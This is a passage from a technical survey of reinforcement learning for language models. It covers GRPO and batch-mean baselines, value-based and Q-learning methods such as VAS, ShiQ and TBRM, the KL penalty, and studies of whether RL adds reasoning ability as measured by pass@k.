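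GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also do more harm in control. With pass-or-fail rewards and 16 rollouts, the standard deviation of a mixed group is never below 0.24, so the division multiplies advantages by about four at most. With continuous rewards, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. In Pendulum with 25 actions, the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile of group standard deviations grew from 22 to 657 during training. The division gives starting states with almost identical results as much weight as those where the policy has much to learn, and GRPO with the division fell behind Dr. GRPO on this task.

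### Does the backward pass assign credit?

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, yet it trains models to solve long problems. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) proposes that some of the missing per-token credit assignment happens during backpropagation.

The argument starts with an imaginary rollout in which every step is smooth, so a small change in one state changes all later states and the reward by a calculable amount. Working backwards from the reward then gives the sensitivity of the final reward to the state at each step. This sensitivity is called the *costate*, and its average over possible futures is the gradient of the value function. The backward pass therefore provides information about value even though no critic has estimated it.

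Text breaks this chain, because choosing a token is a jump rather than a smooth change. But a transformer has a second path. Its attention layers let each position read from earlier ones, so gradients from later tokens also flow back to earlier positions without passing through the choice of token. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that the missing part is small when the policy has a clear favourite. They bound it by

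$$K\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $K$ is a constant that depends on the network. For a choice with a branching factor of 1.2 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the square root is about 0.12, compared with 1 for a uniform choice.

The bound is weakest where the policy is undecided, which is often where credit matters most. The exact result also assumes a smooth reward and continuous actions, whereas a checker gives a pass or a fail. In actual GRPO, the backpropagated signal reflects how earlier computations affected the probabilities of later tokens. All those tokens share one advantage, so the signal does not necessarily separate the steps that led to the reward from those that did not.

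The experiment tests a related prediction, that reinforcement learning helps most when a model has both a strong costate signal and room to improve. The researchers took pretraining checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and trained each with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability of the correct label, which is smooth. Across checkpoints, their score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement. Combined with the reward before GRPO, it had a correlation of 0.73 with the reward afterwards.

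These correlations suggest that the score gives some information about which checkpoints are ready for reinforcement learning. But the answer is a single label, so the test cannot show how credit spreads across thousands of tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues describe the setup as partly toy-like.

### Neither a critic nor groups

Groups have costs of their own. A budget of 128 rollouts covers only 32 prompts in groups of four, and each group has to wait for its slowest member. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, describe a method from NVIDIA that uses one rollout per prompt and no critic. Its baseline is the average reward of the whole batch, across different prompts:

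$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} R_j$$

In a controlled comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on either 128 prompts with one rollout each or 32 prompts with four rollouts each. The only other difference was the baseline, which was the batch mean in the first case and the group mean in the second. Over 30 evaluations on AIME problems, the batch mean was ahead by an average of 0.43 points. After update 3,000, the group mean was ahead by 0.22 points. Both differences are smaller than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next, about 0.8 points.

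The choice of problems probably favored the batch mean, because the model initially solved each of them between 20 and 80 percent of the time. If success rates are spread evenly over that range, the average squared advantage, a rough measure of noise, is 0.25 with the batch mean. Comparing each rollout with the other three in its group gives 0.29, because an average of only three rewards is noisy. If the policy instead solved half the problems 5 percent of the time and the other half 95 percent, the batch mean would still give 0.25, but the group comparison would give 0.06. Comparing rollouts within small groups is most useful when the problems differ widely in difficulty.

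FlashREINFORCE also changes how much each rollout counts:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i m_i\,A_i\,\bar\rho_i, \qquad \bar\rho_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$ in that rollout. Dividing by $T_i$ gives each rollout the same total weight, which keeps long failed rollouts from dominating the update. After the researchers switched a partly trained model to averaging over all tokens, the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8 to 45.3 percent within about 150 updates. With the original averaging, it fell slightly to 17.2 percent.

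The factor $m_i$ is 1 or 0 and removes rollouts that have become too stale. For each token, Hu and colleagues measure how far its probability has moved from $p$ to $q$:

$$d = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A rise in a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.02, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.0012 gives about 0.00002, although both are increases of 20 percent. If the average over the rollout exceeds a threshold, the method drops the whole rollout. Dropping only the tokens whose probabilities changed too much would leave later tokens that still have them in their prefixes. In a test with a mathematics model, training collapsed by step 1,237 when single tokens were dropped, but stayed stable through 2,160 steps when whole rollouts were dropped.

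The baseline determined whether training worked in this experiment, although in theory it only reduces noise. On problems that called for a Python tool, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.2 percent with the batch mean as the baseline. When failed rollouts contributed nothing to the update, as they would with rewards of 0 and no baseline, the model stopped using the tool and averaged 9.8 percent.

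FlashREINFORCE also beat ordinary GRPO on tool use, by 67.1 to 60.3 percent with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. The lead probably comes from the new loss and the filter for stale rollouts, which these GRPO runs lacked, rather than from dropping group averages. Group averages did just as well in the controlled comparison, where they were used with the same loss and filter.

Hu and colleagues did not train a critic for comparison, and they acknowledge that a critic could assign credit more precisely across the turns of a long task. SAO did much better with its critic than with an average of each prompt's recent rewards, but that test used a different baseline and loss, so it does not settle how a batch mean would compare with a well-trained critic.

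## Why Q-learning is rarely used on language models

Yang and colleagues found that value-based methods such as Deep Q-Networks (DQN) are almost absent from language-model training. Three common explanations are that the vocabulary is too large, the horizon is too long, and a pretrained model outputs probabilities rather than Q-values. Newer methods handle some of these difficulties better than others.

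### The Q-learning update

Q-learning corrects one Q-value after each action. If action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the update with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which is the reward plus the best value currently predicted from the next state. DQN trains a network to reduce the squared gap to this target. It computes the target with an older copy of the network so the target doesn't shift at every step. For text with a single final reward and no discounting, the target for every token except the last is the highest Q-value at the next prefix.

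The Q-learning target doesn't depend on which policy chose the action, so Q-learning can use rollouts from an earlier version of the model, another model or people, without importance ratios. Suppose two old answers share their first 200 tokens, and then one fails and the other succeeds. Averaging their outcomes gives the shared opening a value of 0.5. Q-learning gives it a value of 1, because a good policy would choose the continuation that succeeds.

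Methods that reuse data, such as Q-learning, help most where data is hard to collect. *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, an essay by a researcher who works mainly on such methods, mentions a robot dog that learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes. A physical robot would need months to collect as many samples as a language model generates in reinforcement learning. Language models can produce fresh rollouts much more easily, which weakens the case for Q-learning, although rollouts for agents are still hard to collect.

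Text also makes old data harder to recombine. In a maze, two routes may cross at a junction, and Q-learning can join the start of one to the end of the other. In text, the state is the whole prefix, so two answers that have diverged can never reach the same state again. Q-learning can then use one answer to estimate values along the other only if the network generalizes between similar prefixes.

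### The maximum picks out overestimates

Suppose every possible next token has a true Q-value of 0.5, but the network's estimates contain random errors. The highest estimate will almost certainly be above 0.5, and Q-learning copies it into the target. If the errors follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum of $n$ estimates exceeds the true value by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

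This limit on the overestimate is 2.4σ for the 18 actions of an Atari controller and 4.85σ for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. With σ = 0.05, the overestimate is at most 0.12 in Atari and 0.24 in text. Multiplying the number of actions by about 7,000 only doubles the limit, so vocabulary size alone cannot explain why Q-learning works for Atari but not for text.

The calculation assumes that all estimates are equally accurate, which is wrong for text because most tokens hardly ever appear in the data. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a new output layer to a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to predict a Q-value for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Rare tokens received so few updates that the Q-values predicted for them could be almost arbitrary.

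The researchers needed the value of each prefix to build their training targets. They could average the predicted Q-values over all tokens, weighted by probability, or use only the Q-value of the token the model had sampled. The second option is noisier in principle, but it worked much better because it mostly left out rare tokens.

Restricting generation to the most likely tokens also helped greatly. Results were similar for cutoffs up to about 2,000 tokens and worse above that. Han and colleagues also tried networks that predict a value for the prefix and a separate correction for each token, so that a token with little data keeps roughly the prefix's value. These did better, but not as well as a network that predicted only prefix values.

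### Q-learning on proposed actions

Another way to reduce overestimation is to have a language model propose a few actions and take the maximum Q-value over only those. With five proposals, the upper bound on overestimation falls to 1.8σ, and the proposals are less likely to be actions that the network's training data didn't cover.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this on text games in which each action is a short phrase, such as "go to a room". A frozen Qwen model wrote five suggestions, and a simple rule matched each one to a legal action. A separate network, built on the small language model BERT, predicted a Q-value for each suggestion. The agent sampled from the suggestions, favouring those with high Q-values. The Q-learning target also took the maximum Q-value over the suggestions instead of over all legal actions.

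DQN and Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the Q-values of actions absent from the data, were both trained on a fixed set of past attempts at object-moving tasks in ALFWorld, where up to 50 actions are legal. DQN scored 0.27 with all legal actions and 0.49 with suggested actions. Conservative Q-Learning scored 0.03 with all legal actions and 0.80 with suggested actions. In a cooking game with at most eight actions, Conservative Q-Learning with suggestions learned to deliver the dish after training on about 1,000 recorded steps, but without suggestions it failed even with 12,000.

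More suggestions are not always better. A Q-network trained by the DQN version on new attempts raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 0.19 to 0.62 with five suggestions and 0.77 with ten. With 15, the score fell to 0.65. Yan and colleagues suggest that a longer list is more likely to include the best action, but also includes actions the Q-network was not trained on.

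These experiments show that a language model can make Q-learning more efficient, but they do not test Q-learning as a way to train the language model, which stayed frozen. The agent also cannot choose an action that the language model never suggests.

### Errors that accumulate over the horizon

Each Q-learning target includes the prediction for the next step, so errors can accumulate from the end of the rollout back to the start. If each step adds an upward error of 0.001, the estimate at the start of a 1,000-token answer is too high by 1, which is as large as the entire reward.

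*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolates this problem with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of 256 to 4,096 states and two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The paper compares ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 actual rewards before it uses a prediction. The second version needs 1/64 as many predictions to carry information from the end of the lock to the beginning.

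Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's Q-values were much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Because the lock has only two actions, a large action space cannot explain the failure.

Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on difficult simulated robot tasks, using fixed datasets of up to 1 billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual size. One task required a robot arm to move eight cubes, and another required a humanoid to find its way through a large maze. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the cube task. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters improved some results but did not help on the cube task.

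Using several actual rewards before each prediction improved results on many tasks, including the final level of performance. On some tasks, splitting the policy in two helped more, with one part choosing a subgoal and the other choosing actions to reach it. The split helped even in pure imitation, which uses no Q-values, so accumulated errors in Q-values were not the only obstacle. SHARSA, which shortened the horizon in both ways, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them.

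All of these are control tasks, with small networks that started untrained and states described by short lists of numbers. A pretrained language model might generalize better and make smaller errors, but many language-model rollouts are much longer. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* puts the current limit at roughly 100 meaningful decisions. A 1,000-token answer may involve fewer than 100 because many of its tokens are nearly forced, but one-step Q-learning still adds a prediction at each token. Treating each turn of an agent as one action would reduce the number of predictions.

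One-step Q-learning also spreads a final reward backwards even more slowly than bootstrapped critics do. If each prefix had its own Q-value, a 1,000-token answer would need 1,000 updates before its first token received any credit.

### Adding values to a pretrained model

Replacing a pretrained model's last layer with an untrained one that outputs Q-values discards what the old layer learned about which tokens are plausible. Most methods therefore keep the original probabilities and use Q-values to adjust them.

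Snell and colleagues introduced Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), an early Q-learning method for language models, in 2022. It learns from a fixed set of texts with rewards. It estimates high but realistic values from the actions that appear in the data, instead of taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary. During generation, the Q-values raise or lower the original model's token probabilities.

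Han and colleagues adapted ILQL to learn from newly generated text and found that it worked, but less well than their own method. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) trains code models on fixed data with policy gradients instead of Q-learning, because ILQL's developers had reported instability when turning Q-values into a policy. The cause of such instability is also hard to find because Q-learning has no explicit policy during training.

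Han and colleagues' method, Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), relies on the fact that a token's Q-value is the value of the prefix it creates. With $s \oplus a$ for the prefix $s$ extended by token $a$,

$$Q(s,a) = V(s \oplus a)$$

When any reward comes at the end and is not discounted, a token's Q-value equals the value of the text with that token added. A network with a single output can therefore provide every Q-value, and rare tokens no longer need their own output weights. But the network must evaluate each candidate token separately. With a vocabulary of 128,000, choosing the tokens of a 1,000-token answer this way would take 128 million evaluations. Full Q-learning would need the same number to compute its training targets.

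VAS avoids most of this computation by evaluating only the most likely tokens, usually 20, and giving all the others the average value of those 20. It then samples from

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\bigl(V^{\pi_0}(s \oplus a)/\beta\bigr)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen original model and a smaller $\beta$ gives the values more influence. VAS takes no maximum during training, because its network only learns how well the original model does from each prefix. The network's targets therefore don't change as they do when a critic has to follow a policy that is still learning.

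In comparisons of summaries judged by GPT-4, VAS beat PPO 60 percent of the time and was about equal to choosing the best of 128 complete responses. If the value network is as large as the language model, evaluating 20 candidates takes about 21 times the computation of ordinary generation, while choosing from 128 responses takes at least 128 times. A 1-billion-parameter value network could guide a 7-billion-parameter model, though less effectively.

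VAS needs no access to the model's weights. Han and colleagues used it with GPT-3.5, whose interface gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. With one worked example in the prompt, VAS raised the success rate at using a home-search tool from 62.8 to 84.5 percent. But VAS needs extra computation whenever the model is used, whereas PPO and GRPO need it only during training.

### Log-probabilities as Q-values

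A penalty for moving away from a reference model makes it possible to read Q-values directly from the policy. At a given prefix, the best policy maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Q^*$ is the reward to expect after a token, minus later penalties, if the best policy continues. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another must bring no gain. The bracket must therefore have the same value for every token, and this common value is the value of the prefix, $V^*(s)$. Rearranging gives

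$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage. Suppose the reference model assigns two tokens equal probability, their Q-values are 0.7 and 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 95.3 and 4.7 percent, and the prefix's value is 0.64. The first token's advantage is 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06, which equals 0.1 times the logarithm of 0.953/0.5.

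Because the probabilities add up to 1, the value also has a formula of its own:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is a soft version of the maximum in Q-learning, and it gives less weight to tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. A token with a reference probability of one in a million needs a Q-value about 13.8β higher to count as much as one with a probability close to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference must be 1.4, which is more than the range of a pass-or-fail reward. With $\beta = 0.002$, an overestimate of 0.03 is enough, so a weak penalty offers little protection from overestimates.

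VAS improves on the original model but does not reach the optimum, because it does not account for the better choices the best policy would make later on. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the original model, which succeeds 10 percent of the time after the first and never after the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, VAS makes the first token 2.7 times as likely as the second, while the best policy would make it about 2,200 times as likely.

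### ShiQ

A language model's raw scores for tokens, called *logits*, can't simply be used as Q-values. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining does not constrain the overall level of the logits. For Q-values, that level represents the value of the prefix.

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) shows why a language model's original logits are a poor starting point for Q-learning. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already the best policy, so training should not change it. A straightforward Q-learning loss would still change it, because the arbitrary levels of its logits do not satisfy the Q-learning equation.

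ShiQ makes three changes. It includes the reference model's log-probabilities in the logits, so that the trained model can generate text by itself. It measures the level of the logits relative to the reference model, so that every prefix starts with a value of zero. Finally, it adds up the terms from each token to the end of the answer, so that the final reward reaches every token in the first update. For a response $y$ with reward $R$, the loss is

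$$L = \sum_t \left(R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)} - \beta\bigl[v(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\bigr]\right)^2$$

Here $y_{\ge t}$ is the rest of the response from token $t$, and $v(s)$ is the log-sum-exp of all logits at prefix $s$. The last term is the model's estimate of the prefix's value. ShiQ therefore needs no critic, target network or new output layer. It also needs no importance ratios, because the equation behind the loss holds for every response that the reference model could produce.

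Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ by training a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on responses scored by a reward model. ShiQ earned about as much reward as Contrastive Policy Gradient, even though it learned from individual responses rather than pairs. ShiQ did better on tasks that required calling software functions over several turns, because it could use the reward from each turn. The comparisons did not include PPO or GRPO, and they used only training data collected in advance.

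### One equation for the whole response

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM) reduces the method to one squared term per response. Adding up the advantages along an answer, with the penalty included, shows that for every possible response $y$ to prompt $x$, the best policy satisfies

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = V^*(x)$$

TBRM takes the value of the prompt from the logits at the first token and trains the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The values of all later prefixes cancel, so errors can't accumulate through them. But the update gives every token in a response the same weight, as in GRPO. ShiQ keeps a separate term for each position, so its weights can vary from token to token.

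*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with PPO and GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows average scores on six test sets.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
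| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and took 22.5 percent less time. It was also 3.1 times as fast per step as GRPO with four responses, but scored about one point lower. Where TBRM beat PPO and GRPO, the margin was also only about one point, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a value-based method can perform about as well as they do than that it is superior.

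The experiment also doesn't test Q-learning's main attraction, its ability to learn from old data, because the model trained on fresh responses at every step. Yuan and colleagues do prove that TBRM can approach the best policy using data from any source. Their bound on the data required grows only polynomially with the horizon, if the old data covers the states that other policies would reach.

This condition is hard to meet for text. Because a state is the whole prefix, the bound's coverage term can grow exponentially with length, much as importance ratios for whole rollouts do. The theorem is more reassuring when different routes can lead to the same state, as in a maze.

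### The overlap with policy gradients

TBRM and GRPO are more similar than their origins suggest. If we subtract the penalty from each response's reward, as on the left-hand side of the last equation, all responses to a prompt have the same adjusted reward under the best policy. We could therefore train the model by reducing the variance of the adjusted rewards within a group. The gradient of this variance leads to the ordinary policy-gradient update, with the group average as the baseline.

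Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) establish this equivalence between TBRM's objective and a variant of GRPO in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, and explain why the penalty helps with old data. Without it, wrong answers still have negative advantages under the best policy, so training on a fixed set of responses can push the model away from that policy. With the penalty and the right baseline, every advantage is zero at the optimum, whichever policy generated the responses. Within the broad class of updates they study, the only other way to keep the optimum stable is to use importance ratios for whole responses, which are impractical on long text.

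Policy-based methods can reuse data as well. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method that trains on older rollouts matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code, with far fewer samples. It leaves training value functions on old data to future work.

### Which objections are principled

Errors accumulate when one-step Q-learning is used on long text, because each target depends on another imperfect prediction. This is a principled objection to one-step Q-learning, but not to value-based methods in general. ShiQ and TBRM, for example, use the final reward directly, though this brings back some of the noise that bootstrapping was meant to remove.

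The size of the vocabulary is a weaker objection to Q-learning. The difficulty comes from having little data on rare tokens, and methods can avoid the worst errors by choosing only among tokens that are likely under the model. However, this restriction excludes the best token when the model assigns it a low probability.

The mismatch between probabilities and Q-values comes from how early methods were designed, not from a basic limit. The logits can represent both if training also learns the value of each prefix.

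The practical case for switching to Q-learning is still modest. A value-based method that uses the final reward and a penalty can become almost the same as a policy gradient, and trainers already have well-tested software for policy gradients. Long agent tasks would be a better test of Q-learning than short mathematics problems, because their rollouts take enough compute to make reusing old data worthwhile.

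## How pretraining biases what reinforcement learning finds

Policy-gradient methods train a policy on rollouts it generates itself, so its existing tendencies determine what it can learn from. A behaviour that is more likely under the base model appears in more rollouts, is rewarded more often and becomes more likely still. This can happen even when two behaviours receive the same reward.

### How a head start grows

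Suppose a base model tackles a type of problem with algebra 90 percent of the time and with a table of cases 10 percent of the time. Each strategy succeeds half the time. There are then four outcomes: correct algebra (45 percent), wrong algebra (45 percent), a correct table (5 percent) and a wrong table (5 percent). If the policy has a separate score for each outcome, the average policy-gradient update changes the score of outcome $i$ in proportion to

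$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward, here 0.5. The score for correct algebra rises by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the score for a correct table by only 0.025. After one step of this size, algebra works 61 percent of the time and tables work 51 percent. Algebra has had nine times as much practice, and from now on it really is the better strategy.

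By the time overall success reaches 90 percent, the policy uses algebra 95 percent of the time. Algebra then succeeds in 92 percent of attempts and tables in 57 percent. With further training, the policy almost never uses tables. Algebra would eventually dominate even if tables had started with a success rate of 60 percent, because the score of a correct outcome rises in proportion to how often the policy produces it.

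A real network shares parameters between strategies, so practising one may improve the other. But limited sampling adds to the bias. With eight rollouts per prompt, 43 percent of groups contain no attempt that uses a table. Once every rollout in a group succeeds, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so they can't restore a lost strategy.

A randomly initialised HalfCheetah controller also collects its own data and can settle on the first gait that works. Which gait it finds first depends on chance, so different random seeds may lead to different gaits. But runs that start from the same language model all start with the same tendencies, so repeating the runs does not remove the bias.

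Pretraining still makes learning possible, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it a double-edged sword in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that generated random tokens would almost never earn a reward. But when a pretrained model generates text unlike what it learned to generate in pretraining, the result is usually nonsense, so training discourages such text.

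### Convergence on one pretraining style

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed this narrowing in models whose training data they controlled. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text that included up to three sets of solved problems, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

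The 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during the first pass over the problems. Its accuracy also rose most during that pass. Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct, fell slightly towards the end.

Training did not always converge on the most common format. One model initially wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in TinyGSM's, yet it converged on TinyGSM's. This is compatible with the algebra example, where training favors the strategy that produces the most correct answers. A rarer strategy can do so from the start if it is accurate enough.

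The model did not always converge on the most accurate format. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining left the initial shares about the same, and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but this time the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. The outcome also depended on model size. With the three-format mixture, the 1-billion-parameter model came to favour ordinary language, although that was its rarest format at the start.

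### The KL penalty

Trainers can also keep the policy near its starting point on purpose, by penalizing it for moving away from the reference model. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy over whole responses is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

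With a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the weight of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. Correct responses that use algebra would therefore stay nine times as common as those that use tables. The penalty prevents this ratio from growing, but also from shrinking.

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how far success can rise. If the reference model succeeds 1 percent of the time, the best policy succeeds 2.7 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 60 percent with $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6 percent with $\beta = 0.1$. People who train reasoning models often set $\beta$ to 0.001 or less. At 0.001 the factor is about $10^{434}$, so the penalty puts almost no limit on the best policy's success rate. A penalty this small can matter only through its effect on the policy during a training run of limited length.

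Many recipes leave the penalty out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and several others that did well without it. In Skywork-OR1's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty held the policy so close to the reference that scores on AIME 2024 levelled off. Two other projects kept the penalty and also reported large gains.

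NVIDIA's technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for a small penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) when training starts from a model that already writes coherent reasoning. The penalty helped keep entropy from collapsing, but it came to dominate the loss as the policy moved away from the reference. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. If training reached the best policy before each replacement, two stages would apply the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ twice, which is the same as halving $\beta$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses resets at every outer iteration of training.

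Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the penalty preserves variety. When Zhao and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01, some solutions in ordinary language survived, pass@64 stayed stable and single-attempt accuracy was about the same. Yue and colleagues compared a coefficient of 0.001 with no penalty and also found similar single-attempt accuracy, but pass@128 was much lower with the penalty. The two studies used different models, problems and coefficients, so the effect may depend on the setting.

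### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart by giving the base model many attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

To estimate this without drawing many separate sets of $k$ attempts, they drew $n$ attempts, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ includes a correct one:

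$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also tested models for code and for problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

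The table shows how the two measures changed while Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The test set has 821 similar problems.

| Training steps | Training set, pass@1 | Training set, pass@256 | Test set, pass@1 | Test set, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

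Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 0.5 percent. Training raises the first rate to 60 percent and cuts the second to 0.05 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 30 percent, but average pass@256 falls from 86 to 56 percent, because the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts drops from 72 to 12 percent.

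Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers. PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms produced similar results, so the choice of algorithm did not explain the pattern. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap. A model trained instead on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every $k$.

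### What many attempts can and cannot show

A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could already produce an acceptable answer, but it may have been of no practical use on that problem, because a user with no way to check answers could not pick out the correct one.

The base model may also reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer for 64 percent of its problems. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Of 25 such problems from GSM8K, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could guess, the same was true of five out of six clear cases. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the code results, because a program is very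 unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

If a model fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts, we can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3 percent. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no number of failures can prove that it can't produce a solution. A success rate of one in 10,000 may be enough for reinforcement learning to work with if the training run is long, but one in a trillion is effectively zero.

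### ProRL and the retest

NVIDIA's *ProRL* argues in response that the base model catches up over many attempts mainly in fields that pretraining already covered thoroughly, and that longer training on varied tasks can extend what a model solves. The project started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and used GRPO with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours that used the same starting model and methods. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but they don't show whether the base model would catch up given many attempts.

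Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested the ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per question in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of them also co-wrote ProRL. The table counts the questions that the base model and the second ProRL model solved at least once.

| | Both | Base model only | ProRL only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 62 | 9 | 127 |
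| Other tasks | 1,039 | 113 | 39 | 666 |

ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model had missed, but missed 175 that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are random, because a model expected to solve a question once across all its attempts will still miss it 37 percent of the time. But chance alone would not produce so many more losses than gains. Another reason for the gap is that the base model had solved many more questions than it had missed. ProRL lost 6.8 percent of the questions the base model had solved and gained 5.7 percent of those it had missed, so the rates were much closer than the counts.

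Results varied widely between tasks. On a graph-colouring task, training raised success with one attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but the starting model and the trained model both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts, so training had made an existing ability reliable. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the first ProRL model scored 28 percent with one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent and the starting model scored 40 percent. On three other puzzles, including a larger version of graph colouring, the ProRL model still led at the highest number of attempts tested.

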